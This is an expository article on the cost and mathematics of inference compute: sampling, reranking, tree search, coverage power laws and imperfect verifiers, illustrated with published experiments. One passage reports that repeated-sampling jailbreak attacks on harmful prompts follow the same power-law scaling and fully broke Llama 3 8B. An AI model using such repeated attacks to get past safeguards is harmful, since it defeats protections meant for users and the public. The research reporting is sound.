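# Inference compute as the cost of AI capability gains made without training

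## What inference compute is and how it buys performance

Inference compute is the computation an AI model uses each time someone runs it, while training compute is the computation a developer uses once to produce the model. For most of the history of large language models, better performance came mainly from more training. But a trained model will often do better on a hard problem if its user pays for more computation. The extra computation can go toward many attempts at an answer, a search through partial solutions, a checking program that picks the best candidate, or longer reasoning before the answer. Such gains can come without retraining, but the user has to pay for the extra computation every time. The amount needed determines who can afford the extra capability and, where AI systems do AI research, how much research a fixed stock of chips can yield.

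### Counting the computation

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a short word or part of a longer one. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. To produce one token, the computer runs the text through the model's layers, multiplying by the parameters. This is called a forward pass, and it gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 10,000 forward passes.

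The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the two rules of thumb that most later estimates use. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and this costs about twice as much again. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter written at Google DeepMind, shows where the factor of two comes from. Every matrix of parameters needs two further multiplications of the same size, one to find how the error depends on the parameters and one to find how it depends on the matrix's inputs, which the earlier layers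 need in turn. Two plus four gives six:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

"Processed" covers tokens read as well as tokens written, as Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, count them.

One example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the amount that Sardana and colleagues report for Meta's Llama 3 models.

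| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One 10,000-token answer | 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| One hundred such answers | 100 × the line above | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Training therefore uses as much compute as 45 million hundred-sample answers. The parameter count cancels out of that figure. A training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, so for any model trained on 15 trillion tokens, inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed 45 trillion tokens in use. A service handling a million requests a day would take about twelve years to reach that total with single answers of this length, and 45 days with a hundred samples per request.

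The rules are approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations in detail and got totals 12% above the training rule for Llama 2 7B and 20% above it for Llama 2 70B. The rules leave out attention, among other things. Attention is the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text, and the compute it uses per token grows with the length of the text. According to the formula in *How To Scale Your Model*, attention in a large model uses as much compute as everything else only at around 64,000 tokens. For the 10,000-token answer above, it would add roughly 15%.

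A bigger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters. For these models, the estimate should count only the parameters active for each token, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does when estimating training emissions. A model can be very large in total and still need fairly little compute to run.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 prompts, ran each prompt five times on each of 47 model configurations. This took about 56 million tokens per configuration, or roughly 13,700 per attempt, so the 10,000-token answer in the example is not unusually long. The whole leaderboard used about 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 100 billion active parameters. Training the example model would take about 6,000 times as much compute.

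### Four ways to spend it

The Game of 24 can illustrate all four methods. The player must use basic arithmetic to combine four numbers, each used once, to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 100 relatively hard games. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because it tested several methods on the same model and recorded their costs.

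Repeated sampling means generating many independent answers to the same problem. The software picks tokens partly at random, so one attempt may begin with 13 − 9 and another with 4 + 9. With written-out steps, a single attempt solved 4% of the games, while at least one of a hundred attempts was right in 49% of them.

Reranking, also called best-of-N, adds a verifier that scores the N candidates and returns the top one. For this puzzle, the verifier can be a few lines of code that evaluate the expression and check whether it equals 24. Without a verifier, one can return the most common answer, but this solved only 9% of the games with a hundred samples. In about 40 games out of 100, a correct answer was probably among the samples but was not the most common one.

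Tree search applies the judging to partial solutions. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose possible first equations and then rate whether the numbers left over could still reach 24 ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"). The program kept the five best candidates and repeated the process for each of the three steps. This solved 74% of the games, or 45% when the program kept only one candidate per step. The advantage comes from catching early mistakes, since around 60% of the single attempts had already gone wrong at the first equation. *LATTS* (2025) describes one of many variants, lookahead search, which extends each candidate a few steps further before scoring it.

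In a long reasoning trace, the model tries and discards steps within one continuous text. For example, it writes 4 + 9 = 13, fails to find a solution using 13, 10 and 13, then goes back and tries 13 − 9 before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, made this the standard way to use inference compute.

### How much training the methods need

Repeated sampling needs no extra training. Neither did the tree search on the Game of 24, where an off-the-shelf model both proposed and judged the steps. Whether reranking needs training depends on the verifier. A calculator, unit test or proof checker needs none, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have one. *STEC* (2026) divides the substitutes for these checkers into trained and training-free. The trained ones are reward models, which learn to score whole answers or individual steps and add the cost of labelled examples and a training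 run. The training-free ones use an existing language model as the judge. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) warns that a learned scorer can give high scores to confident wrong answers as the number of candidates grows.

Gains from long reasoning traces are hard to separate from training, because the ability to use them well is at least partly trained. Developers train it with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for attempts that end in correct answers. This can take a lot of compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on its initial training.

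Researchers disagree about how much of the habit models already had before RL training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) used models without this training and repeatedly resampled parts of each answer, favouring whole answers that the model already rated as likely. They reported single-answer results comparable to those of an RL-trained model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) called existing versions of this technique computationally prohibitive and offered one that returned answers more than ten times faster.

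*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) then tested the original method. The method added 2 to 4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the harder 2025 AIME exam, it raised one small model's score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but choosing the most likely token at every step gave 13.3%. Across four pairings of model and benchmark, the RL-trained models stayed about 5 to 14 points ahead. The comparison covers only small models with a cap on answer length, so it does not settle whether the same holds for large ones. But it suggests that, on hard problems, extra sampling does not fully replace RL training. If so, the gain from a long trace requires training compute as well as inference compute.

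### Why the cost is easy to miss

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use. In the worked example, training spread over 100 billion answers comes to 6.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per answer, under 5% of the compute needed to generate a single-sample answer. Inference compute can't be spread in this way, because the hundred-sample answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP every time. Ord compares the older economics of language models to those of software, which has a large upfront cost and a low cost for each additional customer. Heavy inference removes that advantage by raising the cost of serving each customer. If a model needs 100 times the inference compute to reach some level of performance, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of it.

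A larger model costs more to run on every question, easy or hard, whereas a user can use 1,000 times the normal inference compute on one difficult proof and nothing extra on the rest. Because inference compute can partly substitute for training compute, this flexibility is very useful to anyone with a few valuable problems. It also means that a model has no single running cost, since the cost depends on how much inference compute each question gets.

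Published scores often omit how much inference compute was used. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 benchmark papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. They found no stated token budget in 42 and no stated cost cap in 57, which is one reason they want scores reported against compute. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a success took a little compute or a lot. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a tight length limit can also make a capable model look unable to do a task, by cutting off its response before the answer.

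### Four measures that can disagree

Inference compute can be measured in FLOP, tokens, dollars or waiting time, and a method can use little of one and a lot of another. Yao and colleagues recorded the following for each Game of 24 puzzle.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | 33% |
| Best of 100 with written-out steps | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | 49% |
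| Tree search | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | 74% |

The number of tokens written is a poor guide to cost. Tree search wrote fewer tokens than the hundred written-out attempts but cost over 50% more. Its row also shows fewer tokens read, and at the same prices, fewer tokens of both kinds can't cost more. The count of tokens read is probably too low, because a hundred samples can share a few readings of the instructions, while tree search has to send fresh instructions with every call.

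Outside estimates have a similar problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates that the search probably used over 100 times the compute of a single attempt, based on a count of about 70 nodes with four model calls each. The recorded number of output tokens gives a ratio closer to 80.

Token counts are also hard to compare across models, because by the 2-FLOP rule a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes ten times the computation of one from a 7-billion-parameter model. Counting FLOPs corrects for that but leaves out memory. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a moderately sized model that needs 8 gigabytes just to hold its working record of an 8,000-token text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), on models that pass internal states to one another, notes that moving and storing those states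 can affect cost and delay even where the FLOP estimate falls. Dollar figures reflect all of this, but they also include the seller's margin and change as prices do.

Waiting time depends on how much of the generation can run in parallel. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second. A hundred answers of 10,000 tokens each, run at once on enough chips, are ready in under two minutes. A single trace of a million tokens uses the same compute by the 2-FLOP rule but takes nearly three hours, because each token depends on the ones before it.

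### Non-model gains

Running more inference is one of several ways to improve a model's performance after its developer has finished it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements "non-model gains" because they do not come from initial training or the standard refinement after it. Inference gain comes from more computation at the time of use. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model: tools, elaborate prompts, teams of cooperating agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from resources the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised government equipment. Goemans and colleagues expect three more sources to matter later: robot bodies (embodiment), models that go on learning in use (continual learning), and the combined effects of very wide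 deployment (diffusion).

The categories overlap, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. Tree search counts as a systems gain because it is a program built around a model, and as an inference gain because it works by using more compute. "Non-model" doesn't quite mean "without training" either, since fine-tuning for a narrow use counts as a systems gain. They also credit reinforcement learning with making models more responsive to extra inference.

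One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any of these methods can achieve. The reply is that cheaper ways to reach a given capability make it available to more people, even if the best results still need the best models. Results on the Game of 24 support the objection, at least on a small scale. Tree search solved 74% of the games with GPT-4 but only 19% with the older GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, the figure was 64%. When GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 judged, it was 31%. Most of the loss came from weaker proposals, since a judge can't select a good first equation that the model never proposed.

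## The mathematics of repeated attempts and imperfect checkers

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each sample independently succeeds with probability p, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 69 samples at p = 1% and about 693 at p = 0.1%. For small p the number is close to 0.69/p, so cutting p to a tenth means drawing ten times as many samples. A 95% chance takes about 3/p, or roughly 300 and 3,000 samples in these two cases.

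If a verifier detects the first correct answer and sampling stops there, the average number of attempts is 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt uses c FLOP, the expected compute per solution is c/p. A 10,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a problem with p = 1% takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on average. Giving up after a fixed number of attempts doesn't change the compute per solution, because it lowers the expected compute and the chance of success in the same proportion. A model that uses a tenth as much compute per attempt as another uses less per solution if it succeeds more than a tenth as often.

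### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than its problems

Problems in a benchmark differ a lot in difficulty, so putting the average success rate into the coverage formula overestimates coverage. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows this with 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, succeeds on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when difficulty varies, the formula with the average rate always gives an upper bound on coverage.

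A hypothetical benchmark shows how the gap develops. Half of its problems have p = 10%, a quarter have p = 1%, an eighth have p = 0.1%, and so on. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved.

| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 16% |
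| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 8% |

Within each group of problems, where a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the unsolved share is close to zero once the number of attempts, k, passes a few times 1/p. But there is always a harder group left, and the total unsolved share only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. This is a power law, with the total falling roughly as k^−0.3.

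*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this mechanism to explain why the average success rate improves as a power law when the coverage formula gives much faster, exponential improvement on any single problem. Earlier experiments had found the power law both for mathematics problems and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. In those experiments, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a·k^−b. At high coverage, that logarithm is almost equal to the unsolved share.

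They first checked individual problems, using Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and several leading models of the time on 159 harmful prompts. Each problem and prompt did improve exponentially, so the power law had to come from the averaging. They then worked out the average for several possible distributions of p and proved a general condition for the power law. For large k, the aggregate follows k^−b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild assumptions, the converse also holds. If p is spread evenly from zero upwards, b is 1. A smaller b means that more problems have p close to zero and coverage improves more slowly.

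An exception in the data fits this account. Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would allow. Attackers broke the model on every prompt within the sampling budget, so no tail of nearly impossible prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate.

It is less clear why benchmarks have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat power laws. In either case, the exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems, so it could be quite different for other tasks. The tail can also depend on how much the model has learned in training, as it does in the solvable linear model studied in the 2026 paper *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*.

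Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived the same kind of curve from a simpler model, in which a system has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Levi drew each problem's failure probability from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts then falls as k^−β, where a small β means that the system almost always fails on many problems. Fits to published coverage curves gave a β of around 0.35.

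Levi also tried a model in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts become less and less independent. It matched the curves well too, so we can't tell from a curve's shape which explanation is right. Bay and Yearick's measurements support the explanation that problems vary in difficulty. They used five separate sessions in which a very small Llama model attempted each of 500 problems 256 times. After accounting for the difficulty that attempts at the same problem share, they estimated a correlation of only about 0.0007 between those attempts.

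### The price of the next percentage point

On a single problem, halving the chance of failure takes a fixed number of extra attempts, such as 69 when each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Under a power law, halving it means multiplying the number of attempts by 2^(1/β), which is about seven when β is 0.35. The next table assumes that exponent, 50% coverage after ten attempts, no impossible problems, and that sampling stops on each problem once the model has solved it.

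| Rise in coverage | Maximum attempts per problem, before | After | Attempts per additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 10 | 10.6 | 29 |
| 90% to 91% | 990 | 1,340 | 3,300 |
| 98% to 99% | 99,000 | 715,000 | 800,000 |

The last column is c/p again, with c set to one attempt and p falling as the remaining problems get harder. If any problems had p = 0, coverage would stay below 100% no matter how many attempts were made. Levi's model allows for this with a factor for the maximum coverage.

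Such extrapolations are unreliable. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that a curve can be the sum of two power laws. The results of a small experiment then mainly reflect the steeper one, so they give too optimistic a forecast for large budgets, where the flatter one dominates. They also found that the fitting method of Schaeffer and colleagues (several of whom are co-authors of the newer paper) gives too much weight to very hard problems. The newer paper's method directly models the counts of successes and failures, and its predictions were closer to the true curves in tests with 10,000 samples per problem.

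A user with a fixed budget and many problems also has to decide how to divide it among them. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, planning one more attempt after k earlier ones adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number of solutions. For the sixteenth attempt, this value peaks at p = 1/16, or about 6%. By then, the model has probably solved much easier problems and will probably fail again on much harder ones. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that the best plan therefore makes no attempts at problems that are hopeless at the given budget. On workloads that the model mostly failed, the best published rule for giving harder problems more attempts captured at most 13% of the possible gain.

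In practice p is usually unknown, and each failure should lower the estimate of it. Bae used a verifier and a related model's past success rates on the same problems to guide the attempts. At an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of problems solved in the hardest workload from 14% to 27%. Without such information, no policy Bae tested did better than giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn.

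### A verifier that makes mistakes

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Suppose instead that the verifier passes correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Each attempt then produces a correct answer that passes with probability pt, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. If the system returns the first answer that passes, the probability that it is right is

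accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The accuracy of the accepted answer does not depend on the number of attempts, k. With p = 5%, t = 1 and f = 2%, the accuracy is 0.05/0.069, or about 72%. Taking more samples only raises the chance that some answer passes the checker.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen et al., 2025) derives this formula and the average number of attempts until an answer passes, 1/(pt + (1 − p)f). In the example, that average is 14.5, compared with 20 for a perfect verifier, because wrong answers sometimes end the search early. The cost per correct answer is c/(pt), so a verifier that rejects half of all correct answers doubles it. The user can make up for those rejections by paying for more attempts. Wrong acceptances are a bigger problem because further sampling doesn't remove them.

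| p | Accuracy ceiling, f = 2% | Accuracy ceiling, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 72% | 98% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

An imperfect verifier limits accuracy most on hard problems, which are the ones that need many attempts. If only 0.1% of attempts are correct, reaching 90% accuracy requires a verifier that passes only about one wrong answer in 9,000. Formal proof checkers can meet that standard, but unit tests and language-model judges often can't.

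In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much imperfect checkers matter for code. They treated the unit tests of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and used much larger test suites to find out which passing programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no amount of sampling would let them match it.

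Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even with free compute. Programs that pass on later attempts are less likely to be right, because early failures are evidence of a hard problem. The paper illustrates this with a simple calculation using values from Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy (p = 87%), the rest are hard (p = 13%), and f is 25%. A program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, but one that first passes on the fourth is right only 38% of the time, because three failures almost rule out an easy task. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where human experts regraded accepted answers and found more errors among those that had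 taken more attempts.

Iyengar later measured f on HumanEval and found that it rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how often accepted answers are wrong, whereas f is how often wrong answers pass. A stronger model's wrong answers pass more often, but it gives fewer of them, so a smaller share of its accepted answers can still be wrong. For example, a model with p = 90% and f = 31% has a ceiling of 97%, while one with p = 10% and f = 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%. Because f depends on the model, a developer can't measure a verifier's error rate once and assume that it will hold for the next model.

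Dorner and colleagues show that the ceiling can move if the verifier gives scores instead of a plain pass or fail. Suppose a stricter threshold halves t to 50% but cuts f from 2% to 0.2%. At p = 5%, accuracy rises from 72% to 93%, and the compute needed per correct answer doubles. More inference compute can then keep raising accuracy as long as stricter thresholds remove a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. The final ceiling is hard to predict from a small trial, because two verifiers can perform identically at small budgets and very differently at large ones.

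Checking each answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call gave almost no benefit on MATH-500, but it added 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with 64 candidate answers per question.

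### When attempts affect one another

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same p. Bay and Yearick's measurement suggests that this is close to true for one model answering the same prompt repeatedly at fixed settings. Attempts that build on the same partly written solution are less independent. If every attempt repeats the first, a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

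Attempts by different models are less independent than one might expect. According to Iyengar, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two should have added 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it added 1.6 points.

Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as reflecting on a failed answer or repairing code after seeing test results. In these methods, p changes from one attempt to the next, and coverage is one minus the product of the failure probabilities for each attempt. Suppose an agent starts at p = 1% and gains one percentage point after every failure. It reaches a 50% chance of success after about 11 attempts, compared with 69 for an agent whose p stays at 1%. But p can also fall if the agent gets stuck on a bad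 approach, and coverage can then stall well below 100%. The compute per attempt changes as well, because the agent has to reread its earlier work. The agent also can't make the attempts in parallel.

Bae handles this by counting a whole run, including any self-correction, as one attempt. If separate runs are independent, the formulas apply to them with a larger c and possibly a larger p. A run that costs 20 times as much as a single answer then lowers the cost per solution only if it is more than 20 times as likely to succeed.

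## Controlled experiments on sampling, reranking and tree search

Much of the later work on repeated sampling builds on an experiment that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent answers per problem from two open Meta models, Llama 3 8B and 70B Instruct. The problems were 128 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 128 competition problems (MATH), 130 theorems to prove in the formal language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and a set of programming-contest problems (CodeContests). A fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 real issues from open-source software projects. Each attempt at an issue is a whole session in which a model navigates and edits the code, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per issue and used a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

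Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system at the time. Some very weak models gained the most. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained too little code.

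The scores are out of date because every model in the study is obsolete, but the dollar comparison is still a useful example of how the cost of sampling grows. Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model with single attempts by two leading models of the time. The other DeepSeek rows and the last column below are calculated from the study's price of $0.0072 per DeepSeek attempt, assuming that every issue gets all its attempts.

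| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1 | 15.9% | $2 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $11 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

Five attempts by the weak model solved more issues than one attempt by either strong model, and cost less than a third as much. Increasing the number of attempts from five to 250 solved about 79 more issues. Each additional issue cost roughly $6.70, more than ten times Claude's cost per solved issue.

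The comparison favours DeepSeek in one respect, because an issue counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes the benchmark's own tests. A programmer fixing a new bug usually has no such tests and must choose one of the five patches. In a follow-up, Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the group behind the study, also noted that high coverage doesn't give a high success rate unless the system can pick out the correct patch. The tests were also inconsistent for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, where the same patch could pass or fail, although removing those issues barely changed the results. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

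Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama models at equal FLOP. The 8B model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the 70B model was almost always better on CodeContests. A smaller model with more attempts is therefore a better use of compute on some tasks.

### Why selection fell behind coverage

On MATH, no checker was available to pick out the right answers, so Brown and colleagues tried choosing one answer per problem by majority vote, by the top score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage with Llama 3 8B (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 79.8% to 95.3%, but the success rate of such methods rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%.

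Majority voting fails on problems where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If 5% of samples give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong answer, coverage with 100 samples is over 99%, but the vote will nearly always return the wrong answer. With 10,000 samples, the error is practically certain. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that, as samples increase, the accuracy of majority voting converges exponentially fast to the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one. Weighted voting converges to a similar limit, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by its average score from the reward model. For weighted voting to succeed in the example, the reward model would have to score correct solutions, on average, more than four times as high as solutions with the common wrong answer.

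Picking the top-scored sample could in principle find a rare correct answer, but drawing more samples also produces more wrong answers that the reward model might score too highly, which is the false-positive problem described in the previous section. This experiment used a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, so a better one could have improved the results.

Because a model might reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in 105 correct GSM8K samples by hand. They found it valid in over 90% of the samples, including most of those from problems the model rarely solved. A good enough verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct samples.

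### What each algorithm does, and how many calls it makes

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, generates N answers and returns the most common final answer. It makes no model calls after generating the answers. It needs answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is hard to use on essays or programs.

Best-of-N with a reward model needs the same N answers plus one verifier call for each.

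Beam search needs a process reward model, which scores a solution after each step. In the version tested by Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, N is the number of candidates and M is the number of continuations for each survivor:

1. Generate N possible first steps.
2. Score each partial solution.
3. Keep the best N/M and discard the rest.
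4. Generate M next steps from each survivor, which restores the number to N, and return to step 2.

After the last step, a score-weighted vote chooses among the N finished answers. Other versions, such as the one in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), return the finished candidate with the highest accumulated score. Lookahead search extends each candidate by up to k steps before scoring it in step 2. This gives a better estimate but multiplies the amount of generation by about k + 1.

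Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go, can return to branches it had set aside. Each round has three parts:

1. Starting from the question, move repeatedly to the child with the highest value of Q + C√(ln n_parent / n_child), until reaching a step with no continuations yet. Q is the child's average score so far, n counts visits, and C sets how much the search favours rarely visited branches.
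2. Generate several continuations and estimate the value of each.
3. Update the averages and visit counts on the path back to the question.

For example, with C = 1 and a parent with 20 visits, a child with an average score of 0.7 over 15 visits gets a value of 1.15, while one with an average of 0.5 over five visits gets 1.27. The search selects the second child because its average is based on fewer visits and is therefore less certain.

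The estimate in part 2 can come directly from a reward model or from a playout, in which the language model writes the solution to the end and the program scores the outcome. Playouts are why MCTS uses so much compute. The table compares the methods for solutions of ten 100-token steps. It assumes that the MCTS runs add 160 new steps and that each playout has an average of five steps left to write.

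| Method | Tokens generated | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 16,000 | 0 |
| Best-of-16 | 16,000 | 16 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates, 4 survivors | 16,000 | 160 |
| The same with 3 steps of lookahead | up to 64,000 | 160 |
| MCTS, reward model scores each step | 16,000 | 160 |
| MCTS with playouts | 96,000 | 160 |

Beam search generates no more text than best-of-N but calls the verifier ten times as often. If the verifier caches its computation for earlier steps, it processes only 16,000 tokens. If it reprocesses each partial solution from the start, it processes 88,000, and by the 2-FLOP rule, scoring with a verifier as large as the generator then takes 5.5 times as much compute as generation. Many of the comparisons below don't count the compute used for scoring.

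### Choosing the method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues tested these methods on 500 MATH questions with a version of Google's PaLM 2. The model could not reliably judge steps or correct its own answers, so they had to train it first. The gains therefore depended partly on training.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind it as the budget approached 256 generations. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. To see why, Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels according to how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, some padded with repetitive steps and others only a step or two long. On levels 3 and 4 it consistently beat best-of-N, and on level 5, the hardest, no method helped much.

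The second experiment compared independent attempts with revisions, in which the model sees up to four of its earlier answers and writes a new one. Revising was slightly better on average. However, it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so a vote or verifier still had to choose among the versions. Accuracy on easy questions was highest when the whole compute budget went to revisions, while harder questions needed a mix of revisions and independent attempts.

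Picking the best method for each difficulty level gave about the same accuracy as best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. In the search experiment, for instance, 16 generations nearly matched best-of-N with 64. But this comparison excludes the compute used to determine difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question, over 40 times the 48 generations saved. They acknowledge the omission and suggest training a model to predict difficulty with less compute. The comparison also excludes the verifier's calls.

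They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and made a single attempt at each question. Both models had the same total compute for training and inference, so the small model could use the compute it saved in training to answer questions. The extra compute per question depended on how heavily people would use the model. By the paper's formula, the small model could use about 258 times its normal inference compute if it would generate 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, but only about 16 times if it would generate 22.

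With light use, the small model did better on easy and medium questions and on some hard ones. It also did better on easy questions with heavier use. The larger model did better on the hardest questions and, with heavy use, on hard questions generally. The comparison favored the small model, since the larger one got no extra samples or verifier.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extended this approach to newer open models. The best method again depended on problem difficulty, and also on the generator and the reward model. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, though the smaller count excludes the process reward model it relied on.

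### Cheaper tree search, with a large verifier

Wu and colleagues compared sampling, MCTS and their new tree search, REBASE, on MATH and GSM8K. MCTS did worse than plain sampling at every compute budget. It used much of its compute on branches that never became answers and often left solutions unfinished, so fewer answers were available for the final vote.

REBASE avoids playouts. At each depth, it gives each partial solution a share of the remaining budget proportional to e^(score/0.1). The most promising ones get most of the compute, but moderately good ones can still be continued. With a budget of 16, four partial solutions scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 get 11, 4, 1 and 0 continuations.

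With Llemma-7B, a small mathematics model, 32 REBASE samples reached 46.8% on MATH-500, while 256 ordinary samples with a weighted vote reached 45.5%. REBASE used about a seventh of the generation compute. It did better on the harder problems and about equally well on the easier ones.

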